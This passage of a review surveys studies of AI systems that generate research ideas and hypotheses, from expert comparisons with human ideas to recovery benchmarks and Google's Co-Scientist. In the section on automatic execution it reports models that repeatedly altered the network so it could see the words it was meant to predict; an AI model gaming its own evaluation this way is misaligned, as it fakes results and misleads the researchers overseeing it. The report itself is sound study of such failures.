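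*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model lists rival mechanisms and the software runs the next simulated experiment where their predictions differ most. The system needed a fifth to a half as many experiments as its strongest competitors. Using mainly GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, it recovered the exact law for 20 of 57 simulated enzyme reactions and the complete network for 14 of 45 simulated sets of interacting genes.

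## Experts compare human and machine ideas, then carry them out (2024 and 2025)

A hypothesis about fake hotel reviews takes minutes to test on new reviews, but a proposal for a new method can take months because somebody has to build the method first. Evaluations of ResearchAgent and similar systems therefore mostly consisted of ratings of the written proposals, and they rarely included ideas from human researchers for comparison.

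Three Stanford researchers compared human and machine research ideas in two linked studies. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked experts to review proposals without telling them which came from humans and which from machines. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid researchers to carry out 43 of the ideas, then asked experts to review the finished projects.

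### Writing the proposals

All the ideas concerned prompting, which means improving a language model's answers by changing the instructions it receives. They covered seven topics, including writing code, solving maths problems and reducing factual errors. Prompting projects need little computing hardware, which made the follow-up study affordable.

The machine ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, it worked in five steps:

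1. The agent searches a database of papers, collects up to 120, and scores them on relevance and on how likely they are to inspire new projects.
2. It writes 4,000 short ideas. Half of the time, it sees ten of the best-scoring papers, picked at random.
3. Software drops every idea whose embedding similarity to an earlier one is above 0.8. About 200 ideas remain.
4. The agent expands these into full proposals and discards any that match an existing paper or need too much labour or hardware. This removes only about 1%.
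5. It compares the proposals in pairs over five rounds and ranks them by the number of wins.

Some of the 200 ideas counted as different were very similar. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" both ask a model to consider several answers at once, but they counted as different ideas because their similarity score of 0.77 was below the cutoff for duplicates.

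The researchers chose a model for the last step by testing how often each could pick the accepted paper from a pair of accepted and rejected submissions to a machine-learning conference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, and GPT-4o 61.1%. Since both models were often wrong, Si also chose 49 proposals by hand from the agent's output. Only 17 of them were among the agent's top 49.

The human ideas came from 49 researchers, mostly PhD students, who had published at least one paper at a major AI venue. Each had ten days to write one proposal, for $300 and a chance of a $1,000 bonus, and they spent 5.5 hours on average. Most came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent was therefore compared with their typical ideas rather than their best.

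### Making the proposals comparable

The human writers chose their topics first, and the researchers matched each human idea with a machine idea on the same topic, so that reviewers would compare the ideas and not the topics. All the proposals followed the same template, which asked for a problem, a motivation, a method, an experiment plan, worked examples and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote them in one style, and Si checked that the human ones had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the two kinds apart were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

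These controls did not equalise length. The machine proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and a longer proposal may look more thorough.

### Reviewers found the machine ideas more novel

The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. Every proposal had between two and four reviewers, who scored it from 1 to 10 on five questions:

| Average score | Human ideas | Agent's top-ranked ideas | Ideas Si picked from the agent's output |
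|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the novelty scale, a 5 means an idea differs from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 means the difference is probably enough. The human ideas scored just under 5 and the machine ideas just under 6. This gap was statistically significant whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The machine ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could be due to chance.

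The written comments were consistent with the scores. Reviewers often found the machine proposals vague about how to build the method, or thought the test data was poorly chosen. One proposal called for further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, although the agent had been instructed to consider feasibility. Reviewers described the human ideas as closer to existing work and more practical. One reviewer did not expect a human idea to be groundbreaking but wrote that it "will probably work".

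The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and measured how often one half's ranking of the best and worst ideas matched the other's. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance and 71.9% for reviews of finished papers about language models at the 2024 conference. Random disagreement makes any single proposal's score unreliable, but it cannot explain why machine ideas scored higher on average for novelty.

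Language-model judges agreed with the reviewers even less. The best was the pairwise ranker that the agent used, with 53.3% agreement. A language-model reviewer from The AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects, reached 43.3%.

### Forty-three finished projects

In the second study, each participant named some preferred topics and received at random an idea from one of them. Nineteen people finished projects based on human ideas and 24 finished projects based on machine ideas. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours, and handed in their code and a four-page paper. They could change experimental details such as the test data, but not the proposed method.

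One human idea, for example, was to make a language model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model would spot questions on the forbidden subject, another would deflect them, and others would answer everything else and check the replies. In the finished project, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell from 49.5% to 24.6%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give. Accuracy on general questions fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. Reviewers gave the project an average overall score of 5.3, where 6 means just good enough for a major conference.

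Fifty-eight experts reviewed the projects without knowing whose ideas they were. The table compares their scores with those that the same ideas had received as proposals:

| Average score | Machine: proposal | Machine: finished | Change | Human: proposal | Human: finished | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
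| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

As proposals, the machine ideas scored about 0.8 points higher overall than the human ideas. After experts carried the ideas out, the machine ideas lost 1.98 points and the human ideas lost 0.63, which put the machine ideas 0.56 behind. The ranking reversed on the other three scores too. Neither group did well, since even a 4 on the overall scale means rejection from a major conference.

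The machine ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. When every review is counted separately, the human projects also ended up significantly better on everything except novelty. But the four or five reviews of each project are not independent, and when each project is counted once, none of the final differences is significant. The study is good evidence that the machine ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse than the human ones.

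Luck may explain part of the fall. The 24 machine ideas that people carried out had averaged 5.38 as proposals, compared with 4.83 for the agent's full set of 49 top-ranked ideas and 5.32 for Si's picks. The human ideas had no such initial advantage. When scores are this noisy, ideas that did unusually well the first time tend to score lower the second time, even if they haven't changed. That could account for perhaps half a point of the overall drop, but not for most of it.

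Careless work on the machine ideas is an unlikely explanation. The people who carried them out spent fewer hours than those who carried out human ideas (94 against 113), but reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the original idea.

### Judging a proposal and judging its result

Si and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to what reviewers can see. Reviewers of a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, and many gave it the benefit of the doubt. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Reviewers of a finished project could see the results, and one noted that a machine idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks was not markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

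Reviewers overestimated how effective the machine ideas would be. They gave the proposals an average score of 6, which means a decent chance of beating existing methods by a moderate margin. The finished projects averaged about 4, between "mostly on par" with existing methods and mixed results. For the human ideas, the reviewers' predictions were right on average.

After seeing the experiments, reviewers also considered things they had overlooked in the proposals, such as missing comparisons, the cost of running the method, and whether it would work on other data. Some of these problems came from the plans. One machine proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Another, Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, had excited a reviewer because it planned for ratings by native speakers. The person who carried it out used a language-model judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer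 criticised the project for this. Six machine ideas lost a planned human evaluation this way, and no human idea did. Removing those six from the analysis made the average drop slightly larger, so the lost evaluations do not explain the drop.

A proposal's score was also a poor predictor of the project's score. The correlation between the overall scores was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For excitement, the correlation for machine ideas was −0.32, but with only 24 ideas even that could be chance. The expert ratings of ResearchAgent's proposals, including those for feasibility and validity, were also guesses based on proposals alone.

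### Looking for the source

A likely reason for the drop in novelty is that a new name can make a familiar method look new until somebody writes out the details. Building the method does not explain the drop, because it does not change whether somebody has already proposed the method. The later reviewers could count papers up to December 2024 as existing work, while the earlier ones could count only papers before July, but this is a less likely explanation because it applied to human ideas as well.

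Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested how often machine-written research documents copy earlier work without credit. They asked 13 experts to look for existing work that 50 such documents resembled, rather than to rate the documents' novelty. The experts found 12 documents (24%) that, without giving credit, either followed the method of an earlier paper step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work. Researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed these cases. Including the cases that Gupta and Pruthi could not confirm, the total was 18 documents (36%).

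One case was Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification, a method the agent proposed in the 2024 study for estimating how sure a model is of its answer. Reviewers gave the proposal an average overall score of 6, just above the acceptance threshold for a major conference. Gupta and Pruthi found that it closely resembled an existing method. It had passed the agent's novelty check, which compared each proposal with the ten most relevant papers the agent could find.

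Automated plagiarism detectors did badly in controlled tests. Ordinary plagiarism software looks for matching wording, so it has little to match when a proposal describes an old method in new terms. Checks that compare claims instead of wording, such as the one in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, are better suited to detecting such copies.

People told to look for sources will probably find more than ordinary reviewers would, and some resemblances may be coincidence. Researchers may also be quick to recognise their own work. The 24% alone does not show that machines borrow more than people, since reviewers in the 2024 study often described human ideas as small changes to known techniques or combinations of them. However, a human author who knows the earlier paper can cite it, and a reader of an uncredited copy may spend months on a method that already exists.

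The rate may also depend on how a system generates its ideas. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated plans from newer systems that work in several steps. Plans averaged 4.17 out of 5 for novelty when the system broke the problem into parts or gave the model very long inputs, and 2.33 when it had the model reflect on its own drafts.

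### Newer models and automatic execution

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and far stronger models have replaced it. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey from September, lists no later results for either the study that compared ideas or the one that carried them out.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to an update. Eleven reviewers blindly scored 96 proposals from six newer models and 96 machine-learning papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals trailed the papers by only 4 points on presentation but by 20 on expected success (50 against 71). In the 2024 study, by contrast, reviewers expected machine ideas to work slightly better than human ones. The newer comparison was harder for the models because the human ideas had already led to papers, whereas the earlier ones were produced in an afternoon. The newer review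 was also less blind, since reviewers labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, and 39% of the papers.

Zhong and colleagues mostly used small or inexpensive models, so the average scores are weak evidence of how the best models would do. One of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, but lower on feasibility, expected success and the overall rating. These scores are predictions, because nobody carried out the proposals as part of the study.

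Software can now do some of that work. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which a language model proposes ideas, writes the code for them and runs the experiments. In each of ten rounds, the model sees earlier ideas with their results. It then produces variations on those that beat the starting method, along with ideas that differ from anything it has tried. The researchers tested the system on two tasks:

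| Task | Starting method | System's best result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve maths problems (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The system matched the human result on the first task, which came from a graduate class that had it as an assignment. It remained far behind the human result on the second, which came from a public contest where specialists had been improving on each other's work. Its winning idea for the maths task was modest, removing two parts of the standard training algorithm and then tuning the settings.

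Feedback from experiments also rewards cheating. During early development, models several times changed the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the test to prevent this. Training a model on the results improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out.

### Explanations of natural and social phenomena

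The two Stanford comparisons and the plagiarism study are all about ideas for machine-learning methods. None of them tested an explanation of something in nature or society, such as why people in a town sleep less in June.

Results are hard to guess in other fields too. A reader of the proposal that pollen keeps the town awake has to guess what air filters would do, just as a reviewer has to guess whether a prompt will work. Expert ratings of an untested explanation are therefore weak evidence that it is correct, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Checking for borrowed ideas also matters in every field, especially where the same thing has several names.

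It is less clear that testing would lower the ratings of machine-written explanations more than those of human ones. A new prompting method has to beat existing methods, which a plausible one often fails to do, whereas an explanation only has to be true. A comparison like the 2025 study would cost far more in medicine, where testing a single idea can take a trial with dozens of patients. The 2026 survey across four sciences, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, has a much wider scope but relies on ratings of hypotheses.

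*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared economics papers written by AI and by people. The AI papers were weaker by 2.23 standard deviations in idea and 0.90 in execution. From the ratio of these two figures, the study attributes 71% of the total gap to ideas and 29% to execution. The percentages are rough, because a standard deviation of idea quality may not matter as much to a paper as one of execution quality. But the gap in ideas was larger, so weak machine ideas are probably not limited to research on prompting.

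## Recovering findings withheld from the system (2024 to 2026)

The Stanford study carried out its system's proposals. A cheaper check is to test a system on questions that researchers have already answered. The tester gives the system a published paper's question and what people knew beforehand, but hides the paper's hypothesis, then scores how close the system's hypothesis comes to the hidden one.

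Suppose a published study showed that the street sweeper wakes people in the invented town. The system would be told that residents sleep less in June and that long evenings delay melatonin, and it would have to propose another cause. It would get full marks for naming the sweeper but none for naming birdsong, even if birdsong also woke people and nobody had studied it. The answer would be easy to guess if the background mentioned that the sweeper starts its summer round at five in the morning. The study might also have been in a language model's training data.

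The programs that repeated Swanson's discoveries under a date limit faced the same kind of test, but with only a handful of answers.

### Hypotheses from social science

Yang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Open-domain Scientific Hypotheses Discovery*, collected 50 recent social science papers to test a system called MOOSE. For each paper, a PhD student noted the main hypothesis, its background and its inspirations, meaning the outside ideas that lead from the background to the hypothesis. One paper's hypothesis was that shoppers are more likely to pay by facial recognition if the customer ahead of them did. Its background was the spread of facial recognition payment, and its inspiration was the herding effect, people's tendency to copy others.

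The student then looked for news reports, Wikipedia articles and similar web pages that covered the same topics as each background and inspiration. MOOSE chose its own background and inspirations from this collection, wrote hypotheses, and revised them using feedback from other copies of the model on their realism, novelty and clarity.

Yang and colleagues had three PhD students rate MOOSE's hypotheses from 1 to 5, rather than scoring whether it recovered the 50 published ones. The full system scored 3.20 for novelty and 3.75 for validity, against 2.28 and 3.58 for the same model prompted directly. GPT-4 also rated the hypotheses. It gave the published ones 3.70 for validity and those from direct prompting 3.95, although direct prompting often did little more than rephrase its input. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 judges validity by how often it has seen similar text. If so, its ratings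 favour familiar statements over correct ones, which is a good reason to compare hypotheses with a known answer.

### Finding, combining and ranking

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MOOSE-Chem*, made that comparison for chemistry. They assume that most chemistry hypotheses combine a background *b* with one to three inspirations *i*, which nobody had previously connected to that background in the same way:

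h = f(b, i₁, …, iₖ)

Generating a hypothesis then becomes a matter of finding an inspiration, combining it with the background, and repeating until the hypothesis is complete. For two inspirations, the probability of reaching the hypothesis is roughly

P(h | b) ≈ P(i₁ | b) × P(h₁ | b, i₁) × P(i₂ | b, h₁) × P(h | b, h₁, i₂)

where h₁ is the unfinished hypothesis after the first inspiration. If a system finds each inspiration 80% of the time and combines it correctly 70% of the time, it succeeds in 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 31% of cases. The formula assumes that the inspirations arrive in one fixed order and that the unfinished hypothesis contains everything the next step needs. Because the process yields many hypotheses, the system also has to rank them.

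Yang and Bing (2026) calculate in *MOOSE-Star* that choosing three inspirations together from ten million papers would mean searching about 10²¹ combinations, while finding them one at a time reduces this to about 30 million choices. This reduction depends on the system recognising that the first inspiration is useful before it has found the others. MOOSE-Chem lowers the risk of missing a useful inspiration by carrying the 15 best unfinished hypotheses into each new round.

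The assumption resembles Swanson's ABC model, where fish oil would be the inspiration for a question about Raynaud's, but it allows several inspirations and does not need a chain of papers to connect them. Discussions with chemists and psychological research on creativity support it. Yang and colleagues argue that it also covers ideas from chance observations and conversations, although MOOSE-Chem can only find inspirations in papers.

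### What MOOSE-Chem recovered

The test used 51 chemistry and materials papers, 47 of them from *Nature*, *Science* or one of *Nature*'s sister journals. PhD chemists divided each into background, inspirations and hypothesis. To find the inspirations, GPT-4o read 15 titles and abstracts at a time and kept three, then repeated this on the papers it had kept. Two passes cut a collection of 300 papers to 12, which on average contained 83.7% of the true inspirations, compared with 4% expected by chance. Four passes cut a collection of 3,000 to about five papers, which still contained 52%. However, the collections were filled out with randomly chosen, highly cited papers, many of which were probably easy to rule out.

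Chemists then scored the hypotheses by how many of the published hypothesis's key points they covered. In an easier version of the test, the system saw only the true inspirations. In the more realistic version, it had to find them among 300 papers. The table counts the best score for each of the 51 papers:

| Score | Meaning | True inspirations supplied | 300 papers to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All key points, or at least three, and no obvious flaws in anything extra | 9 | 0 |
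| 4 | The same, but with obvious flaws in the extra points | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | Two key points, used in a similar way | 22 | 19 |
| 2 | One key point, used in a similar way | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | At least one key point, but used differently | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | No key points | 0 | 6 |

In the realistic version, 21 of the 51 papers reached a score of 3 or more, which Yang and colleagues consider very high. One of these papers proposed that an electrode of nitrogen-doped ruthenium could add deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, from heavy water to ring-shaped molecules. MOOSE-Chem proposed ruthenium particles in nitrogen-doped graphene, with deuterium from both heavy water and deuterium gas, a reactor with palladium membranes, and machine learning to adjust the settings. The expert counted ruthenium and heavy water as matches. Both are fairly natural choices because ruthenium is a common catalyst for adding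 hydrogen to such rings and heavy water is a standard source of deuterium. The scale also doesn't subtract points for extra components at this level, so listing many gives a hypothesis more chances to match.

GPT-4o usually scored hypotheses one or two points higher than the chemists did. It came within one point of them in 54% of cases, while two chemists came within one point of each other in 85%. By GPT-4o's scores, MOOSE-Chem's best hypotheses averaged 4.02, against 2.55 for SciMON's. The averages over all hypotheses were much closer, at 2.56 and 2.28, so most of MOOSE-Chem's advantage was in the best of its many attempts.

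A chemist using the system would have to pick out that best attempt without knowing the answer. In a run with 300 papers, MOOSE-Chem wrote about 150 hypotheses per question and ranked them by its own ratings of validity, novelty, significance and potential. On average, the closest matches to the published hypotheses were 49% of the way down the list, and hypotheses that used none of the true inspirations were 50% of the way down, so the ranking was of little help in finding the answer. When the researchers added the published hypotheses, these landed 65% of the way down. The generated ones may have ranked higher because they were more detailed or included claims about their own importance, and some may have been better. The chemists had scored only the four hypotheses per paper that GPT-4o, which could see the answer, had judged closest to it, so the 21 successes are what a user would get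 with near-perfect selection.

### ResearchBench: twelve disciplines and harder distractors

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 1,386 papers in 12 disciplines, including law, mathematics and astronomy. This time a language model divided each paper into parts. Five PhD students checked its work on 62 papers and found major errors in about 8%.

For each paper, the model under test had to pick the two or three true inspirations out of a list with 75 others. A third of the others were papers that the original cited or that had similar titles, a third came from the same discipline, and a third came from unrelated disciplines. The table gives the share of true inspirations found when the model kept about three papers (4% of the list) or about 15 (20%):

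| Model | Kept 4% | Kept 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 4% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 11.9% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 37.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 44.9% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 83.4% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline here. A model that used the topic to rule out the 50 more distant papers and then guessed among the rest would find about 11% of the inspirations with three picks. GPT-4o found four times as many. But it found 83.7% in MOOSE-Chem's test when it kept the same share of candidates, 4%, so the result depends heavily on the choice of papers and distractors. The result also varied by discipline, from 35% in physics to 75% in energy science.

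Liu and colleagues find the result surprising because an inspiration should not already be known to relate to the question. They conclude that models can find associations nobody has made before. The evidence does not fully support this, because a true inspiration is a paper that the original authors cited, and its connection to the topic may be obvious even if nobody had used it in that exact way. The models also tended to choose papers close to the original.

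They did worse on the other two tasks. Given the inspirations, they scored about 43% to 57% on how closely their hypotheses matched the published ones. When they had to choose the better of two hypotheses, accuracy ranged from about 38% to 82%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the order of the two affected the choice.

### TruthHypo: relations between genes, drugs and diseases

Long hypotheses can match a withheld finding to varying degrees, but some biomedical hypotheses are short enough to mark right or wrong. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, built a test called TruthHypo from a graph of relations that software had extracted from biomedical papers. They gave the model a pair, such as a chemical and a gene, and asked it whether one increases the other, decreases it or has no relation to it. They took the answers from papers published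 from 2024 on and used only relations reported in several papers. The systems could search the graph and the literature only up to the end of 2022.

Always giving the most common answer for each question type would get 41% of the 2,024 questions right. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 43% right from memory and 40% with search. GPT-4o got 62% from memory and 67% with both the graph and the literature.

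To filter out false hypotheses, Xiong and colleagues had a language model split the reasoning behind each one into single claims and check each claim against evidence in the earlier papers and the graph. The groundedness score is the share of claims that the evidence supports. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61% of the time overall and 73% of the time when groundedness was above 80%. Choosing the most grounded of five answers to each question raised its average accuracy over all the questions from 60% to 63%.

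The filter helped less with open-ended hypotheses. Two experts compared 54 pairs, each with one well-grounded and one poorly grounded hypothesis, and judged the well-grounded one more likely to be true 59% of the time. Groundedness also favours reasoning that stays close to published knowledge, so a hypothesis that is new because it depends on an unreported step loses points for that step.

The answer "no relation" is less certain than the others, because it means only that the graph contains no direct relation between the two things, and researchers may not have looked for one. A third of the questions have this answer, so the test probably marks some correct predictions wrong. The questions also name both things, so the system never has to work out which pair is worth studying.

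### More than one right answer

The same facts can have several good explanations, so *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) judges systems' hypotheses against each other rather than against the published one. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases drawn from finished research papers, accident reports, financial analyses and similar documents. One language-model agent rewrites each document as it might have looked before anyone reached a conclusion, and another checks whether the rewrite gives the answer away. Systems then propose hypotheses from the rewrite, and a language-model judge compares their proposals in pairs.

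The hypotheses taken from the original documents competed anonymously. They came fourth of 16, behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and won 58% of their matches. The documents' writers knew how the investigation had turned out, so their hypotheses should have been right more often than the models'. The judge scored grounding, insight and usefulness, but could not check which hypotheses were true. The contest no longer penalises valid alternatives, but it also removes the comparison with a known result, which was the test's main advantage.

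### Scoring against later papers

Another approach is to compare hypotheses with everything that researchers publish afterwards. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, had a system read machine-learning papers on 50 topics in two-month batches, keep notes that it updated with each batch, and write about three hypotheses per batch. A hypothesis counted as a hit if a later paper matched its problem, method and predicted result closely enough in the view of a language-model judge. They compared the system with one that read all the papers at once, and with a version that also labelled each change in the literature:

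| Version | Hypotheses that were hits | Topics with a hit | Originality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated notes | 5.8% | 36 of 50 | 4.20 |
| All papers at once | 3.0% | 15 of 50 | 4.77 |
| Updated notes and labelled changes | 1.4% | 11 of 50 | 5.64 |

The hits preceded the matching papers by an average of 404 days. But versions with more original hypotheses had fewer hits. Hypotheses based on several papers reaching similar conclusions were hits 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for those based on contradictions between papers. Tao and colleagues warn that uncritical use of such a system could increase herding around popular topics. The score measures how well a system predicts what researchers will do, much as the materials test by Tshitoyan and colleagues did, so a correct hypothesis that nobody pursues counts as a miss.

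Other benchmarks from 2026 have the same limit. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a benchmark that allows five forecasts per topic and compares them with papers from the next three months. The benchmark measures whether ideas appear in print, "not scientific value". *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) reports that 74 of 1,176 hypothesis versions (6.3%) had a concrete connection to later papers. It calls this the rate at which they inspired research, but a connection doesn't show that anyone had read the hypothesis. The rate also depended on which papers the search found and probably on how a model formatted its proposals.

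### Keeping the answer out of the test

Despite these faults, recovery tests have several advantages. Once the questions exist, a new model can answer thousands of them quickly, and anyone can repeat the test. Most of the hidden hypotheses also have experimental support, which a reader's high rating cannot provide. Yang and Bing also use recovery for training, with 108,717 papers.

These advantages would be lost if the model had already seen the findings in training, so researchers usually test on papers newer than the model's training text. MOOSE used a version of GPT-3.5 trained on text up to September 2021, and its test papers appeared after January 2023. The gap was much shorter for MOOSE-Chem, with training data up to October 2023 and test papers that went online from January 2024. Yang and Bing trained on papers up to September 2025 and tested on those from October.

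This protection expires, because any model trained on text from 2024 or later may know the 51 chemistry papers. Babaei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAIL*, reused those papers for a newer system, along with a new set of papers from *Nature* and *Science*. They restricted the system's literature search by date, but this cannot remove what a model learned in training. *PreScience* (2026), which introduces a benchmark built from 98,000 recent papers related to AI, notes that many existing benchmarks do not meet the condition that test papers be newer than the model. ResearchBench's automatic extraction allows old papers to be replaced with new ones.

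Testing a model's memory directly is harder. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), researchers gave five models the titles of ten recent papers and asked what the papers contained. They found no reliable recall, but acknowledge that the test cannot rule out contamination because it cannot detect memory of a method or a paraphrase. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests on past events. What a model learned about the period can help it even if the question was not in its training text, and standard contamination tests mostly miss this. *Matter-of-Fact* (2025), a benchmark of claims in materials science, estimates contamination for its own models and advises users to repeat the estimate for every new model.

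Searching can also reveal the answer. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) tested models on 827 forecasting questions that were settled only after the models' training had ended. Without search, measured leakage was below 1%. When the models could search for documents from before the cutoff, it rose to between 17% and 18.5%, so the documents must have contained later information. Systems that search the web for old papers may have the same problem.

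The background is the hardest part to clean of hints. MOOSE-Chem's annotators had instructions to leave out anything from the inspirations or the hypothesis, but to include the existing method most similar to the new one. If the discovery replaced barium chloride with barium sulfate, for example, the background should mention the chloride but not the sulfate. This hides the replacement but strongly suggests what to replace. Yang and Bing check automatically that no background reveals the hypothesis, and HypoArena's second agent does the same. Even with these checks, somebody who knew the answer, or a program that had read it, decided which facts were relevant, and that decision is much of the work in real research.

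Recovery tests can also penalize valid alternatives to the published hypothesis. Yang and colleagues note that a low match does not make a hypothesis bad, and that only laboratory experiments can show whether it is good. Yang and Bing acknowledge that some of the papers they count as wrong inspirations may be good ones. Without feedback on significance, MOOSE-Chem produced hypotheses that matched the published ones better, possibly because that feedback had led the model further from existing work. Tuning a system to score well on recovery may therefore make its hypotheses less ambitious.

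### What a prospective test would need

A prospective test would start with a question that nobody has answered yet, such as one that a laboratory already plans to test. Someone would write the background before the result came in. The system would submit a small, fixed number of ranked hypotheses, so that nobody could pick the best of 150 afterwards. Each hypothesis would have to be specific enough for the result to contradict it, such as "fish oil delays attacks in primary Raynaud's at this dose" rather than "fish oil helps with Raynaud's".

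The organisers would set the scoring rule in advance and seal the hypotheses until the experiment was over, because a laboratory that had read them might change its plans. Specialists would answer the same questions, since a correct prediction shows little if most experts would have made it. The laboratory would have to report every result, including failures. Journals mostly publish positive results, so a test based on papers rarely shows how often a system proposes something plausible and false.

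Such a test would be slow and expensive, and a newer model would probably have replaced the one being tested before the results came in. A quicker test is whether the system can match a result that a laboratory has obtained but not yet published, as Google's Co-Scientist did in 2025. The finished paper cannot be in the model's training text, but the person who chooses the question still knows the answer.

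## Co-Scientist: hypotheses ranked against each other and taken to the laboratory (2025 and 2026)

MOOSE-Chem wrote about 150 hypotheses for each question, and its own ranking was little help in finding the good ones. Google's Co-Scientist, a system of agents running on the Gemini 2.0 language model, uses most of its computing to check and compare hypotheses, according to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026). It compares them in pairs and ranks them much as chess federations rank players. Google also arranged for biologists to test some of the leading hypotheses in the laboratory.

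The preprint *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) first described the system. *Nature* published a revised version in May 2026, with tests of the separate agents, new laboratory results, and the agents' instructions. Google has not released the code, but it is giving researchers access to the system. Schmidgall and colleagues (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, 2026) have since extended the system to run experiments.

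### Six agents and a shared memory

A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. A supervisor program turns it into a plan and gives tasks to six agents, which communicate by writing to a shared memory:

| Agent | What it works from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | the goal, papers from a web search, feedback on earlier hypotheses | new hypotheses |
| Reflection | one hypothesis and related papers | a review of its novelty and correctness |
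| Ranking | two hypotheses and their reviews | a winner and new ratings for both |
| Proximity | all the hypotheses | a map of which ones are similar |
| Evolution | the highest-rated hypotheses | new hypotheses that combine, simplify or depart from them |
| Meta-review | all the reviews and debates | a list of common faults, and a final overview for the scientist |

One example concerns amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of motor neurons, the nerve cells that control muscles. The generation agent proposed that stress chemically alters two proteins in the pores of the cell's nucleus. The altered proteins would trap TDP-43, a protein that forms clumps in most patients' nerve cells, and this would disrupt traffic in and out of the nucleus. The reflection agent split the hypothesis into its assumptions and checked them one at a time. It objected that the hypothesis did not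 explain why motor neurons would be damaged more than other cells.

The ranking agent then wrote a debate in which simulated experts compared this hypothesis with a rival. One expert called the rival more "outside the box" but preferred "the more grounded approach", and the others agreed. The instructions may encourage cautious choices, because they tell the experts that only one of the two hypotheses can be carried out. A person with money for one experiment might also pick the safer idea.

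The tournament is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, and it prioritizes new or highly rated ones. When the evolution agent revises a hypothesis, it enters the new version alongside the old one, so a bad revision does no harm unless it wins. SciMON and ResearchAgent instead replaced each draft with the next.

The meta-review agent applies lessons from one hypothesis to the others. For example, if nine in ten reviews mention that a proposed ALS drug cannot get from the blood into the brain, the agent adds this point to its feedback so that every later review includes a check for it.

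### How wins become ratings

Every hypothesis enters the tournament with 1,200 points. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, uses the difference between two ratings to predict who will win:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Here R_A and R_B are the ratings of A and B, and E is the probability that A wins. After the match, A's rating changes to

R_A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how much one match counts. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

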